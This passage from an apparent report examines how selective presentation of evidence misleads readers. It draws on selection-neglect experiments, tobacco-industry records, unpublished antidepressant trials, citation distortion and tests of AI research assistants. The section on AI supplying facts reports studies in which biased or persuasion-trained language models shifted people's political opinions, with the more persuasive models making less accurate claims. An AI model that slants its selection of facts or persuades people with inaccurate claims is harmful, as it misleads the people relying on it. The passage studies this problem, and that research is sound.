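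Brenner and colleagues then tried a simple remedy with 149 students at Stanford. Before predicting the vote, half of the students rated how strong they expected the other side's arguments to be compared with the ones they had read. This reduced the gap between the two groups of one-sided readers from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, the students expected the missing arguments to be only slightly weaker than those they had seen, so they had a reasonable idea of what they were missing but needed to be asked about it before they used it.

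These experiments measured predictions about other people's votes, so they don't directly show how much one-sided arguments changed the students' own beliefs. The missing material was also easy to imagine, whereas an official who receives five studies out of twenty can't work out what the other fifteen found by reading a background paragraph.

People sometimes draw conclusions from what a source fails to offer. McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) ran four experiments in which participants heard both sides of a dispute. A case that independent judges had rated as weak support for one side often made listeners more confident in the other side. A naive reader would never react this way, because weak support is still support. The reaction makes sense for someone who assumes that each side presents its best case, because if that case is weak, there is probably nothing stronger. The sophisticated official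 reasons the same way about a curator who searched twenty studies and found only five discouraging ones. A curator who includes weak evidence just to lengthen the list may therefore weaken their own case.

### Ignoring what is not on the screen

In legal cases, there is no exact answer to how much a reader should allow for the missing side. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, designed a game that has one. A computer draws six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants earn more the closer they come to the average of the six. Each task runs as follows:

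1. The participant sees one of the six numbers, chosen at random, and guesses whether the average is above or below 100.
2. The computer looks at the other five numbers and shows all those on the side of 100 that the participant guessed. If there are fewer than three of these, it adds random numbers from the other side to make three.
3. The participant estimates the average of all six.

Participants had to answer questions about these rules correctly before they could start. So anyone who had guessed "above 100" could work out that every missing number was 50, 70 or 90, which is 70 on average. For example, someone who sees 150, 110, 150 and 110 should count the two missing numbers as 70 each and answer 110. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130.

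Enke compared 74 people who played this game at the University of Bonn with 38 who played a version in which the screen showed a 70 or a 130 in place of each missing number. Both groups therefore had the same information and differed only in whether they had to think of the missing numbers themselves. The table shows four of the eight tasks.

| Numbers on the screen | Missing numbers | Correct estimate | Average of visible numbers | Mean answer with gaps | Mean answer without gaps |
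|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150, 110, 150, 110 | two below 100 | 110 | 130 | 119.4 | 109.8 |
| 150, 110, 130, 70 | two below 100 | 100 | 115 | 107.8 | 98.8 |
| 50, 90, 50, 130 | two above 100 | 96.7 | 80 | 90.9 | 96.6 |
| 90, 90, 70, 150 | two above 100 | 110 | 100 | 108.1 | 110.3 |

People who saw the gaps filled in were almost exactly right. The others erred toward the visible numbers, by an amount that varied from task to task. Enke scores each answer on a scale where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 is the average of the visible numbers. The mean score was 0.49, so the average participant made about half the error of someone who simply averaged the visible numbers.

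But few people were consistently halfway. Enke also classified individual participants from this group and two others, of 75 people each, who played variants of the game. About a third were close to fully sophisticated, and nearly a quarter ignored the missing numbers almost completely. The rest were harder to classify, and many seemed to change their approach between tasks. Just over half of all participants used the same approach in at least three tasks, and 87% of these either corrected exactly for the missing numbers or didn't correct at all.

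Neither kind of model described so far fits this mixture, because the policymakers in the network model are all naive and the audiences in most of the economic models are all sophisticated. If a committee contained both types, its members could read the same five studies and become nearly certain of opposite conclusions. Discussion might not resolve their disagreement. In an earlier version of the experiment, Enke showed participants the answers of two other people who had received the same numbers, and most participants kept their own answer.

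### Why people forget the missing part

People might make this mistake because they realise that numbers are missing but can't work out the correction, or because they don't think about the missing numbers at all. Enke's results mostly support the second explanation. When he asked participants directly for the likely average of ten numbers that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80% gave the right answer.

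In another version, 75 people estimated the average of eight numbers after seeing four that the computer had picked at random. They knew that the four unseen numbers would average about 100, so someone whose visible numbers averaged 130 should have answered 115. Scores were distributed much as before, with one group answering correctly and another averaging only the numbers they could see. This suggests that warning people about a biased source may not be enough, because some treat the visible numbers as the whole set even when the selection is random.

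Harder arithmetic made people forget more often. Enke compared two versions in which every missing number was a 70, so the correction was equally easy in both. The high numbers were all 130 in the simple version and varied in the complex one, for example 150, 104, 148 and 114. The mean score was 0.13 in the simple version and roughly 0.2 to 0.3 higher in the complex one, even though people spent longer on it. Enke attributes this to the arithmetic using up attention that people would otherwise have given to the structure of the problem. An official working through five technical abstracts probably faces a similar problem.

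Participants did better with a one-line hint on the screen to pay attention also to the numbers they could not see. The mean score fell from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10, so the typical answer became nearly correct, though some people still made large mistakes.

In one variant, participants got feedback on six practice tasks before doing the eight standard ones. After each of three practice rounds, they saw the true average and how much their answer would have earned. They still did as badly on the standard tasks as people with no practice. People with better school grades made the mistake less often. So did people who took more time, but only slightly. Enke estimates that it would take about four more minutes per task to turn a fully naive answer into a correct one, and people spent 48 seconds on average.

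The task in this experiment was in some ways easier than the one officials face. Participants knew how many numbers existed and exactly how the computer chose which to show, while an official usually doesn't know how much evidence a curator has or how the curator selects it. On the other hand, the computer's selection wasn't designed to promote a particular answer, and people might think harder about what is missing when a cigarette company is choosing. The computer also showed people numbers that agreed with their own first guess, which makes it more like a personalised news feed than a propagandist, who pushes everyone in the same direction.

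### Advertised funds and past investments

A company that runs many mutual funds has an incentive to advertise only the ones that have done well. Koehler and Mercer (2009), in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, found that the median performance rank of advertised funds was between the 79th and 100th percentile.

Such a record can mean very little. If a fund's managers have no skill and beat the market half the time by chance, the fund has about a 3% chance of beating it five years in a row. If a company runs twenty such funds and their results are independent, there is a 47% chance that at least one will do so. With a hundred funds, the chance is 96%. An investor who sees only the winning fund will be impressed, but would have much less reason to be if they knew how many funds the company runs.

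In one of Koehler and Mercer's experiments, both novice investors and financial professionals treated the advertised results as if nobody had selected them, unless the advertisement made the selection obvious. In another experiment, a simple cue about the wider set of funds corrected this mistake for a large, well-known company, although skill in statistical reasoning also made a difference. Koehler and Mercer concluded that people generally understand selection but tend to ignore the larger set from which the examples came. Enke reached much the same conclusion using a very different task.

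In the twenty-study library, the equivalent cue would be a note that the five studies came from a set of twenty. The note would help most if the official also knew how the curator chose the five, because the right credence depends on the selection rule as well as the total.

Selection can also mislead people when nobody is trying to persuade them. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) had people play an investment game in which they could learn from other players' outcomes. This record is incomplete because investors carry out only the projects that look promising to them, so nobody sees how the rejected projects would have turned out.

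Barron and colleagues found strong evidence that players failed to allow for this. The bias was worse when the other players were more sophisticated. For example, suppose half of all possible projects would succeed, and earlier investors carried out only those that passed a check. If the check is right about 60% of projects, 60% of the completed projects will be successes, and if it is right about 80%, 80% will be. A newcomer who thinks the completed projects are typical will therefore be more overoptimistic when the earlier investors had better judgement.

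The bias was milder when the players' information was more correlated. In the example, if a newcomer's own check usually agrees with the earlier investors' check, the newcomer will be considering the same kind of project that they carried out. Their record is then a better guide to the newcomer's choices, though still a poor guide to projects in general.

### When people say nothing

According to the unravelling argument, audiences should treat silence as bad news, which would force all but the worst sellers to disclose. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game in which one player has private information and chooses whether to reveal it to another. Informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least when they had no repeated feedback.

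Moderate trust is enough to stop the unravelling. Suppose a seller's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and buyers assume that a silent seller has a quality of 2.5. Sellers with a quality of 1 or 2 gain by staying silent, and the others gain by disclosing. The true average among silent sellers is therefore 1.5, so buyers overestimate it by one point. If buyers never discover their error, sellers with a quality of 2 have no reason to disclose.

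Jin and colleagues also asked players what they believed. The receivers' choices closely matched their stated beliefs, so many of them seem to have believed silent senders were better than they were. The senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld.

The role of repeated feedback here seems to conflict with Enke's result that feedback made no difference. One possible reason is that silence is a single, recognisable event. Someone who repeatedly learns what a silent sender was hiding can see that silence usually means bad news, even without knowing why. In Enke's game, a participant who learned that the true average was 97 had no such obvious clue to the source of their mistake, and only three rounds to find it. Officials are unlikely to get useful feedback of either kind, because they may wait years to find out whether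 a treatment worked and may never learn which studies the curator left out.

### Balanced reports and expert agreement

Giving each side equal space is another kind of selection, and in the model of a balanced journalist, it slows learning without reversing it. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) tested how real readers respond to balanced coverage of the false claim that vaccines cause autism. They randomly assigned 327 people to read news articles that presented claims for and against a link, only claims against it, only claims for it, or unrelated information. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to think experts were divided. This belief partly explained their uncertainty about vaccines.

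This supports the worry about balance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of selecting true findings, because the balanced article included claims that the evidence did not support. A reader who believed those claims could have become less certain even if they knew how many experts accepted them.

In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), Derek Koehler tested whether readers who know how expert opinion is divided can ignore a balanced pair of comments. He gave all participants a complete count of how many experts on a panel favoured each side of an issue. Some participants also read comments from two experts who disagreed.

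Participants who read a comment from each side of an issue perceived less agreement among the experts, although the comments don't change how many experts favour each side, whether the split is forty to two or anything else. These participants also distinguished less clearly between issues with a strong consensus and issues without one. On the strong-consensus issues, they were less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

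Stating the weight of expert opinion did not remove the effect of balance in these experiments, whereas a cue about the wider set did help with mutual funds. The two tasks are not directly comparable, but the results may differ because a vivid disagreement between two people is harder to ignore than a fund's past returns. A summary could correctly state that most studies support a treatment and still leave readers doubtful if it then described one study from each side in equal detail.

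### When an AI supplies the facts

An AI system can combine selection with other ways of influencing people, such as false claims, emotive wording or a fluent answer to every objection. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher and colleagues, 2025), about 300 American Democrats and Republicans talked freely with a language model that had a liberal bias, a conservative bias or no deliberate bias. Participants gave their opinions on political topics and, in a separate task, divided a city's budget between public services.

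People who talked to a biased model were more likely to adopt opinions and make decisions that matched its bias, even when the bias ran against their own party. Those who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected. The comparison with the unbiased model gives a good estimate of the bias's overall effect. But the biased models could also differ from it in tone, arguments and framing, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from their choice of facts.

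Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes a model persuasive. In three experiments, nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 language models, and the researchers checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Additional training for persuasion increased the models' influence by up to 51%, and changes to their instructions by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to each person mattered less. The models that put the most information into the conversation tended to be the most persuasive, and the changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

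This doesn't show that the extra persuasion came from the false claims, because a model that makes more claims gives people more true reasons to change their minds as well as more false ones. The model also selects those reasons, since a model told to argue for one side will mostly present facts that favour that side. But the models were arguing for a side under all of the instructions, so comparing the instructions doesn't show how much influence the models would lose if they presented a representative set of facts.

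Neither trial isolates the effect of choosing among sound studies. A trial could do this by having an AI summarise five studies from a fixed library of studies that researchers had verified. One group of readers would get five studies picked at random, and another would get the five least favourable. The model would describe each study in the same words for every group, so differences in accuracy or fluency could not explain the result. A third group could get the least favourable five along with a statement of how many studies existed and how the model had chosen them. Further groups could get summaries with false claims or more persuasive wording, which would show how much each of these contributed.

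Judging by the twenty-study library, readers who started at 50% would typically reach a credence of about 73% after seeing random studies. The five lowest would leave a naive reader at 6%, and a sophisticated reader who knew the total number of studies and the selection rule at 84%. If readers fell halfway between these two, as Enke's participants did on average, their mean credence would be about 45%, which is 28 points below the group that saw random studies. Even if individual answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, about twenty people in each group would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

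## What company archives and trial records show

Outside experiments, readers seldom find out what a curator left out, but lawsuits and drug regulation have produced two exceptions. Lawsuits in the 1990s made public the tobacco companies' internal papers, including some from the years when they were sending favourable research to doctors. Such papers can show what a curator knew and intended. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug has to report its main trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including any it never publishes. Researchers can compare this full set with the published trials to measure how far the published ones mislead.

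### What the cigarette companies knew and what they sent

In December 1952, *Reader's Digest*, which had the largest circulation of any publication in the world, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The next year, doctors in New York reported that mice painted with cigarette tar had developed tumours. In mid-December 1953, the heads of the biggest American cigarette companies met the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response. The meeting led to the creation of the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to the page *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* on TobaccoTactics, a website that monitors the industry, Hill and Knowlton ran the committee, whose offices were one floor below the firm's in the Empire State Building. Clarence Cook Little, a well-known geneticist, became its scientific director.

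The Tobacco Industry Research Committee introduced itself to the public on 4 January 1954 with a newspaper advertisement, *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*. The advertisement reached an estimated 43 million Americans, according to court papers quoted in *Jan. 4, 1954*, a summary among the released industry documents. In it, the committee told readers that recent research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer. Lung cancer does have several causes, but the committee left out that smoking mattered much more than the others. It later spent much of its research money on subjects such as genetics, immunology and viruses, which had little to do with cigarettes.

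The tobacco industry's booklet of favourable research followed in April. It went to doctors, journalists and policymakers, according to Weatherall and colleagues, who take their history from Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). Oreskes and Conway also found that when the industry adopted this strategy, its own research had already linked smoking to health risks.

The companies must also have known about the published evidence. From 1956, the committee gave its members summaries of new epidemiological studies an average of 2.3 months after publication, according to *The state of knowledge regarding tobacco harm, 1920-1964* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2006). Forster and colleagues also compared the committee's reviews with those of the US Public Health Service and related groups. The committee and the health groups had read much the same evidence, but their public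 statements about it differed significantly.

This is probably the closest historical match to the twenty-study library with two curators. Both organisations had similar studies, so the difference must lie in what they chose to tell people. But their public statements reflected both their choice of which studies to mention and their opinions about the evidence, and the comparison doesn't separate the two.

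### Sharing, denying and funding

Much of the tobacco case concerns the companies' false denials and research funding rather than selective sharing. In *A Brief Review of the Smoking-Lung Cancer Theory*, an address to a cancer association, Little (1960) said that he and his advisory board had placed about $3.5 million in grants with independent scientists over six years.

Some of those scientists reported results that the industry can't have wanted. Time's *The Controversial Princess* described two new reports from medical groups that the committee had partly financed. One found that smoking strained damaged hearts, and the other that tobacco users absorbed 90% of the nicotine they were exposed to. Under biased production, both would have gone unpublished. These grants may have served the industry better as evidence of good faith, or as a way to direct attention to other causes of disease.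 Time added that many people regarded the committee as "only a smokescreen", so at least some of the audience knew that the source was not neutral.

A vice-president of the Tobacco Institute, the tobacco industry's lobbying organisation, described the strategy in a memorandum as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Sharing genuine studies suits that purpose well, because the sender can defend every one of them.

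In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* that the cigarette companies had violated the racketeering law. TobaccoTactics quotes her description of the research committee as "a sophisticated public relations vehicle" for denying the harms of smoking and reassuring the public. Her ruling is strong evidence of intent, partly because the companies could answer with documents of their own in court. A historian has to choose which of millions of company documents to quote, and could make an innocent company look guilty by choosing badly. Milgrom and Roberts describe how curators with opposite aims protect against this.

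The ruling is much weaker evidence about what selective sharing achieved. The government's case rested on fraud, so the judge had to decide whether the companies had schemed to deceive people. Federal fraud law doesn't require proof that anyone believed the deception. She also didn't have to work out how well the companies would have done if they had used only true studies, because they had made false statements too.

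### Did the strategy delay policy?

Americans bought 369 billion cigarettes in 1954 and 488 billion in 1961, a rise of about a third. The industry's campaign could explain this rise, but so could addiction and a huge advertising budget.

In the propagandist model, an effect as large as that of smoking is hard to hide, and American health officials do not seem to have missed it. A study group with members from the National Cancer Institute called smoking a cause of lung cancer in 1957, and by 1959 the Surgeon General had publicly named it the main reason for the rise in the disease. His successor released a much longer report on 11 January 1964. It took ten people fourteen months, and it concluded that smoking was "causally related to lung cancer in men" and called for "appropriate remedial action", according to *Blowing Smoke*, from CSTS, a research centre on tobacco and society. Even so,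 cigarette packets carried no warning until 1966, and broadcast advertising continued until 1971.

The officials who knew the evidence best had reached the right conclusion years before the government did much about it. If selective sharing slowed policy, it probably did so by influencing people who had less time to read the research, such as legislators, family doctors and smokers. Doubt among these people could have made it safer for Congress to wait. The records show that the booklet reached many of them. They don't show what those readers would have believed without it.

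Britain offers a rough comparison because its tobacco industry behaved differently. Berridge writes in *The policy response to the smoking and lung cancer connection* that British companies had closer relations with government than American ones and did not rely on public relations. British policy was still slow. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published their study linking smoking to lung cancer in 1950, but the Ministry of Health did not unambiguously support their conclusions until June 1957. The government banned cigarette advertisements on television in 1965, six years before the United States did, and health warnings appeared on packets in 1971, five years later than in the United States.

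Berridge gives several reasons for the delay that have little to do with propaganda. Tobacco was financially important to the government. Politicians feared losing votes by interfering with a popular habit, and worried that talk of lung cancer would increase the pressure on them over air pollution. They also had doubts about the evidence, because the statistical study of chronic disease was still new and not yet firmly established. The network model can't represent these doubts, because everyone in it agrees on how much a study should count.

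Berridge also criticises histories that present smoking policy as a story of "heroes and villains", many of them based on archival work by campaigners. These histories tend to treat the science as settled from the start and any hesitation as due to conspiracy. Her criticism is fair when applied to accounts of British ministers, but it doesn't clear the American companies, whose own papers record what they were trying to do.

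We can't tell from the comparison how much the American strategy mattered. A British company that could speak to ministers in private had less need to persuade the public, so private influence may have replaced public persuasion. The delay in policy may also have had several causes, each sufficient on its own, a worry that Weatherall and colleagues raise themselves. If habit and tax revenue would have delayed warnings until 1966 anyway, the warnings would have come no sooner without the booklet, even if it misled every doctor who read it.

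A better test would compare the beliefs of doctors a year after they received the booklet with those of similar doctors who did not receive it. Without such a comparison, the archives show only that the industry knew the literature and sent out a slanted part of it to create doubt, and that policy was slow. Selective sharing probably contributed to the delay, but these records don't show whether it added months or years.

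### Every antidepressant trial, published or not

Drug trials allow a much more exact comparison, because companies send the FDA their plans before the trials start. A company can't later hide a trial from the agency or change what the trial was meant to measure. In 2008 Erick Turner and his colleagues used the agency's files to find every relevant trial of twelve antidepressants, then looked for those trials in medical journals. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison for four newer drugs in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022).

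A trial counted as positive if the FDA judged that the drug had clearly beaten a placebo on the main outcome. Each drug's benefit was measured by its effect size, the difference between the drug and placebo groups in standard deviations.

| | Twelve older drugs | Four newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Patients | 12,564 | 13,747 |
| Share of trials that were positive | about half | half |
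| Negative trials that journals reported as negative | 4 of 37 | 7 of 15 |
| Effect size from the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size from the journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Companies published nearly all the positive trials. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* reports that only one from the older group was unpublished. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which uses the same data, counts 23 unpublished trials, so the other 22 were negative. Another 11 negative trials were published in a form that conflicted with the FDA's finding. To a doctor who read all 51 published trials, more than nine in ten would have seemed to favour the drug, when the true share among all trials was about half.

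The distortion looks smaller if you pool the results instead of counting successes. The journals exaggerated the older drugs' benefit by about a third, giving an effect size of 0.41 instead of 0.31. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random patient on the drug has a 61% chance of doing better than a random patient on placebo at the higher effect size, and a 59% chance at the lower one. The drugs beat placebo on either figure, but someone who relied on the journals would overestimate the benefit. The official who saw the five best studies in the library made the same kind of mistake.

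The missing trials are a case of biased production. The published trials are also distorted in ways that go beyond selection. The companies published every trial of fluoxetine (Prozac), yet its effect was 10% smaller in the FDA's files than in the journals, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias*. Missing trials can't explain that gap, so it must come from how the articles reported their results. For the other drugs, the effect was up to 41% smaller in the FDA's files.

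Readers of the journals would have had trouble noticing any of this. A common check for missing studies is to plot each trial's result against its size, because the plot often looks lopsided when small trials with disappointing results are missing. In *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, these plots of the published trials didn't suggest that smaller trials showed larger benefits.

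Vilazodone, one of the newer drugs, comes closest to the twenty-study library. Its maker ran seven trials, two positive and five negative, and published only the positive ones. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of beating placebo convincingly in any one trial. The chance of two successes in two trials would then be 1 in 1,600, while the chance of at least two in seven would be about 1 in 83. The full record is still decent evidence that vilazodone does something, but it is much weaker evidence than the published trials alone appeared to provide. The drug's effect size was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA's files.

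Most of the unpublished trials tested lower doses than the one the FDA approved, which could be a defense of the maker. When Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the agency had clearly approved, the effect size was 0.33 in both the journals and the files. But they point out that the FDA approves the doses that do well in trials, so this comparison leaves out many of the disappointing results. Not seeing the other trials matters little to a doctor prescribing the approved dose, but it matters a good deal to someone asking how reliably the drug works.

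Two negative trials of desvenlafaxine show how a company can publish everything and still mislead. An article pooled the trials and changed the method of handling patients who dropped out, which produced a statistically significant benefit. Turner and colleagues pooled the same trials using the original method and got an effect size of only 0.10, which chance could easily explain. The article reported that each trial had failed on its own, but only on the fifth page of its results and not in the abstract.

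Reporting seems to have improved. Journals accurately reported 47% of negative trials, up from 11%, and the two newest drugs had no unpublished or misreported trials. Requirements to register trials in advance may have helped, though lawsuits and bad publicity also pressured antidepressant makers. The newer group contains only four drugs, the last approved in 2013, so it can't show how companies behave now.

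These records measure distortion far better than the tobacco papers do, but they don't show its effects. The FDA had every trial when it approved these drugs, so selective publication can't have misled it. Doctors, patients and insurers relied on the journals, but Turner and colleagues didn't study whether these groups would have chosen differently if they had seen every trial.

### How citations can hide published studies

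Ordinary doctors had difficulty finding the hidden antidepressant trials, but even a study published in a journal can have no influence if nobody mentions it. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced how this happened in research on a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many researchers believed that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, builds up in patients' muscle fibres and damages them. Greenberg collected all 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations between them.

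Only ten of the papers that mattered to the dispute contained original data on whether the protein was there. Four supported the claim, but all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of these six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28. The remaining seven had five or fewer affected fibres, in samples that typically contain thousands.

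The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers, or about fifty each, compared with about two for each of the critical ones. The laboratory behind the supportive papers had also written two of the critical ones and went on to neglect them too, so personal rivalry doesn't explain the difference. Its researchers never cited one of the two again, although they cited other original studies of the protein 104 times.

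Review articles then increased the imbalance. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains of papers that each cite the next. By 2007 there were 220,553 paths supporting the claim and 28 criticising it. Four reviews by a single research group lay on 95% of all paths, so a newcomer who followed the references in a recent paper would almost certainly have passed through one of those reviews and arrived at the supportive data. The reviews had the same effect as a curator for the whole field, though Greenberg thinks that many later authors may not have known that the critical studies existed.

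Some authors also misreported what they cited. Three papers cited a study as confirming the claim, although it had found no trace of the protein in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Over successive papers, authors also repeated a guess about the order in which the damage occurs and came to state it as fact. To isolate the effect of citation choice, Greenberg altered the citation network on a computer so that papers making the claim also cited comparable critical work. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked among the field's authorities.

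This is good evidence that selection can create an appearance of agreement without anyone organising it. However, Greenberg did not test whether the claim was true, and his simulation assumes that the critical papers deserved equal notice, although authors sometimes ignore a study because it is weak. But he argues that the supportive papers had serious technical faults, including a failure to count how many fibres were affected, so quality is unlikely to explain a ratio of fifty to two.

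He also chose a single claim, which leaves open how often this happens. Others have since found similar patterns. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes the literature on removing bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The 51 follow-up studies cited one another heavily, but an article that questioned whether the operation worked received only two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* applies a related method to two popular claims about irrigation, one about food and the other about water, in documents published as recently as 2025. It measures how many citation chains end in a document that gives no source for the claim or doesn't make it at all. The problem there is missing support rather than missing criticism, but readers overlook both because few of them follow a citation to its end.

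Greenberg's study came closer than the others to examining a real decision. He requested 27 funded grant proposals from the US National Institutes of Health and received nine, eight of which contained slanted citations or invented facts. Of their 23 citations to original data, 20 were to the supportive papers, one was to a critical paper, and two misrepresented a critical paper as support. The agency therefore funded projects whose applicants had given it a selective account of the literature. Because all of these applicants had won their grants, Greenberg couldn't check whether those who cited the critical studies were more likely to be turned down.

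## Tests of AI systems that find and summarise research

Greenberg couldn't rerun the history of β amyloid research to see what would have led authors to cite the neglected studies. AI research assistants are easier to study because a tester can ask the same question many times, change one word of it and see which studies disappear from the answer. Researchers published many tests of these systems in 2025 and 2026. Most measure how many relevant studies a system found, or whether it described them correctly. Far fewer measure whether the studies it left out would have changed a reader's mind.

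### How a research assistant reaches an answer

Most research assistants join a search engine to a large language model, a program that generates text. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, describe the usual design. A search system collects documents that seem relevant, and the model receives them along with the user's question and writes an answer with links to its sources. "Deep research" tools search and read several times over before they write a long report. Findings can drop out at each step:

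1. The model turns the question into search terms, which can miss studies whose authors used other words.
2. The search system looks for matches. It can't return studies outside its index, and it may reach only the abstract of an article behind a paywall.
3. The search system ranks the matches, and the model may read only those near the top.
4. The model chooses which documents to cite. When Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested You.com's deep research tool, it listed 57 sources per answer on average and cited only about a third of them.
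5. The model reduces each cited study to a sentence or two, which can leave out doses, sample sizes and doubts.

The selection of studies in an AI system's summary may be skewed by accident or to serve a goal. Accidental skew has a cause other than the conclusion, such as a preference for free articles, but it will still favour one conclusion if the free articles happen to. Skew serves a goal when the choice of which studies to leave out depends on which conclusion somebody wants. To tell the two apart, a tester has to change the wanted conclusion and keep everything else the same. The skew will change direction if it serves a goal and stay the same if it is accidental.

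### How much of the literature the systems find

A systematic review is a good standard for judging a search, because reviewers search databases by written rules and screen everything they find. In *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, Bencze, Sokolowski and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT's deep research tool and two human reviewers to find recent studies on AI and dental implants. The reviewers spent 13 and 15 hours and ended up with 23 eligible studies. ChatGPT took 19 minutes and found 11 of them, but it also listed two articles that don't exist.

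Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, used four published systematic reviews on cardiac resynchronisation, a pacemaker treatment for heart failure. For each review, they asked ChatGPT-5, with web search on, for the same number of clinical studies as the review had included. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) reports a test of seven research agents on a narrower task, in which each agent had five attempts to find up to 20 articles from before 2005 on how calcium binds to a protein in heart muscle.

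Two larger benchmarks use experts' reference lists instead of systematic reviews. *TaxoBench* (2026) checks how many papers an agent can find out of those that experts cited on a topic, and *ReportBench* (2025) makes a similar comparison with published survey articles.

| Test | System | Share of the experts' studies found |
|---|---|---|
| Bencze and colleagues | ChatGPT deep research | 48% |
| Di Febo and colleagues | ChatGPT-5 with web search | 42% |
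| *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus* | Best of seven agents | about half |
| The same test | GPT-5.5 | 39% |
| *TaxoBench* | o3, the best of seven agents | 21% |
| The same test, repeated | Best of three newer agents | 25% |
| *ReportBench* | OpenAI Deep Research | 3.3% |
| The same test | Gemini Deep Research | 3.6% |

The lowest figures are partly due to the shortness of the reports. In *ReportBench*, OpenAI's tool gave about ten references per report, and 38.5% of them, or about four, matched the survey. If four references are 3.3% of a survey's references, the surveys had roughly 115 each, so a report with ten could not have found more than about 9%. The dental figure is also a little unreliable, because 12 studies should be missing if ChatGPT found 11 of 23, but the article's topic-by-topic account lists 17.

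The experts' lists are not complete either. In the main part of Di Febo and colleagues' test, three cardiologists rated articles without knowing which tool had found them, and they judged 90% of ChatGPT-5's articles clinically relevant. Some of the studies that it found but the reviews lacked may have been worth including. But together, the five tools tested, including the standard medical database PubMed, still missed 26 of the 59 studies in the four reviews.

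AI systems seem to be better at judging studies they are given than at finding them. Spitale and Germani (2026) report in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that machines screening articles for systematic reviews now miss no more of the relevant ones than human reviewers do, though they let through more irrelevant ones. Bencze and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which AI tools used for searching missed a median of 91% of studies. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* reports that language models can write good search terms but can't yet be trusted to search or screen alone.

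None of this shows that readers reach false conclusions. If a system missed studies at random, its readers would mostly end up less certain. An official who saw a random half of the twenty-study library would typically reach a credence of 88%, compared with 98% from the whole library. But if the system found 85% of the discouraging studies, 30% of the encouraging ones and half of those with five successes, it would still find about half of the library, and the official would typically end up at 42%.

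The average official moves away from the truth only if the system is at least 2.4 times as likely to find a discouraging study as an encouraging one. That is a large skew to arise by accident, although a smaller one would still distort the official's confidence. The share of studies found doesn't show whether there is a skew, so testers would have to compare the results of the studies the system found with the results of those it missed. They would also have to repeat the search. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, a small test of six chat tools, found that most of them gave different researchers very different citations for the same prompt.

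### Which papers the systems favour

Accidental skew can arise when models tend to cite famous papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked the references supplied by ten models and examined those that were real. Depending on the model, the median real reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, compared with 50 to 100 for the median paper in the four fields covered. The paper attributes this difference to what models most readily recall from training.

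Between 77% and 92% of the real references were free to read, compared with 50 to 55% of the literature as a whole. If relevant papers are free at the same rate as the wider literature, the models were roughly three to ten times as likely to cite a given free paper as a paywalled one. The preference for famous papers may explain part of this, if famous papers are more often free.

The two models that favoured famous papers least, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, also invented references most often. Perhaps models make more mistakes when recalling obscure papers. If so, telling a model to cite lesser-known work from memory could reduce its preference for famous papers but lead it to invent more references.

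The preference for highly cited papers seems to persist when a model can search live, although live search should help because the model no longer depends on memory. In Di Febo and colleagues' test, the articles that ChatGPT-5 found had a median of 130 citations, against 31 for those from PubMed. The studies ChatGPT-5 found were also larger, with a median of 381 patients against 110, though that difference might be chance. If famous studies do tend to be larger, a preference for them will often lead readers to better evidence.

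In the β amyloid literature, the supportive papers had nearly all the citations, so a system that ranked papers by citations would probably have shown readers only those. Any new paper written with its help would then have widened the citation gap. Whether a preference for highly cited papers misleads readers depends on how those papers came to be highly cited, which a test of citation counts can't measure.

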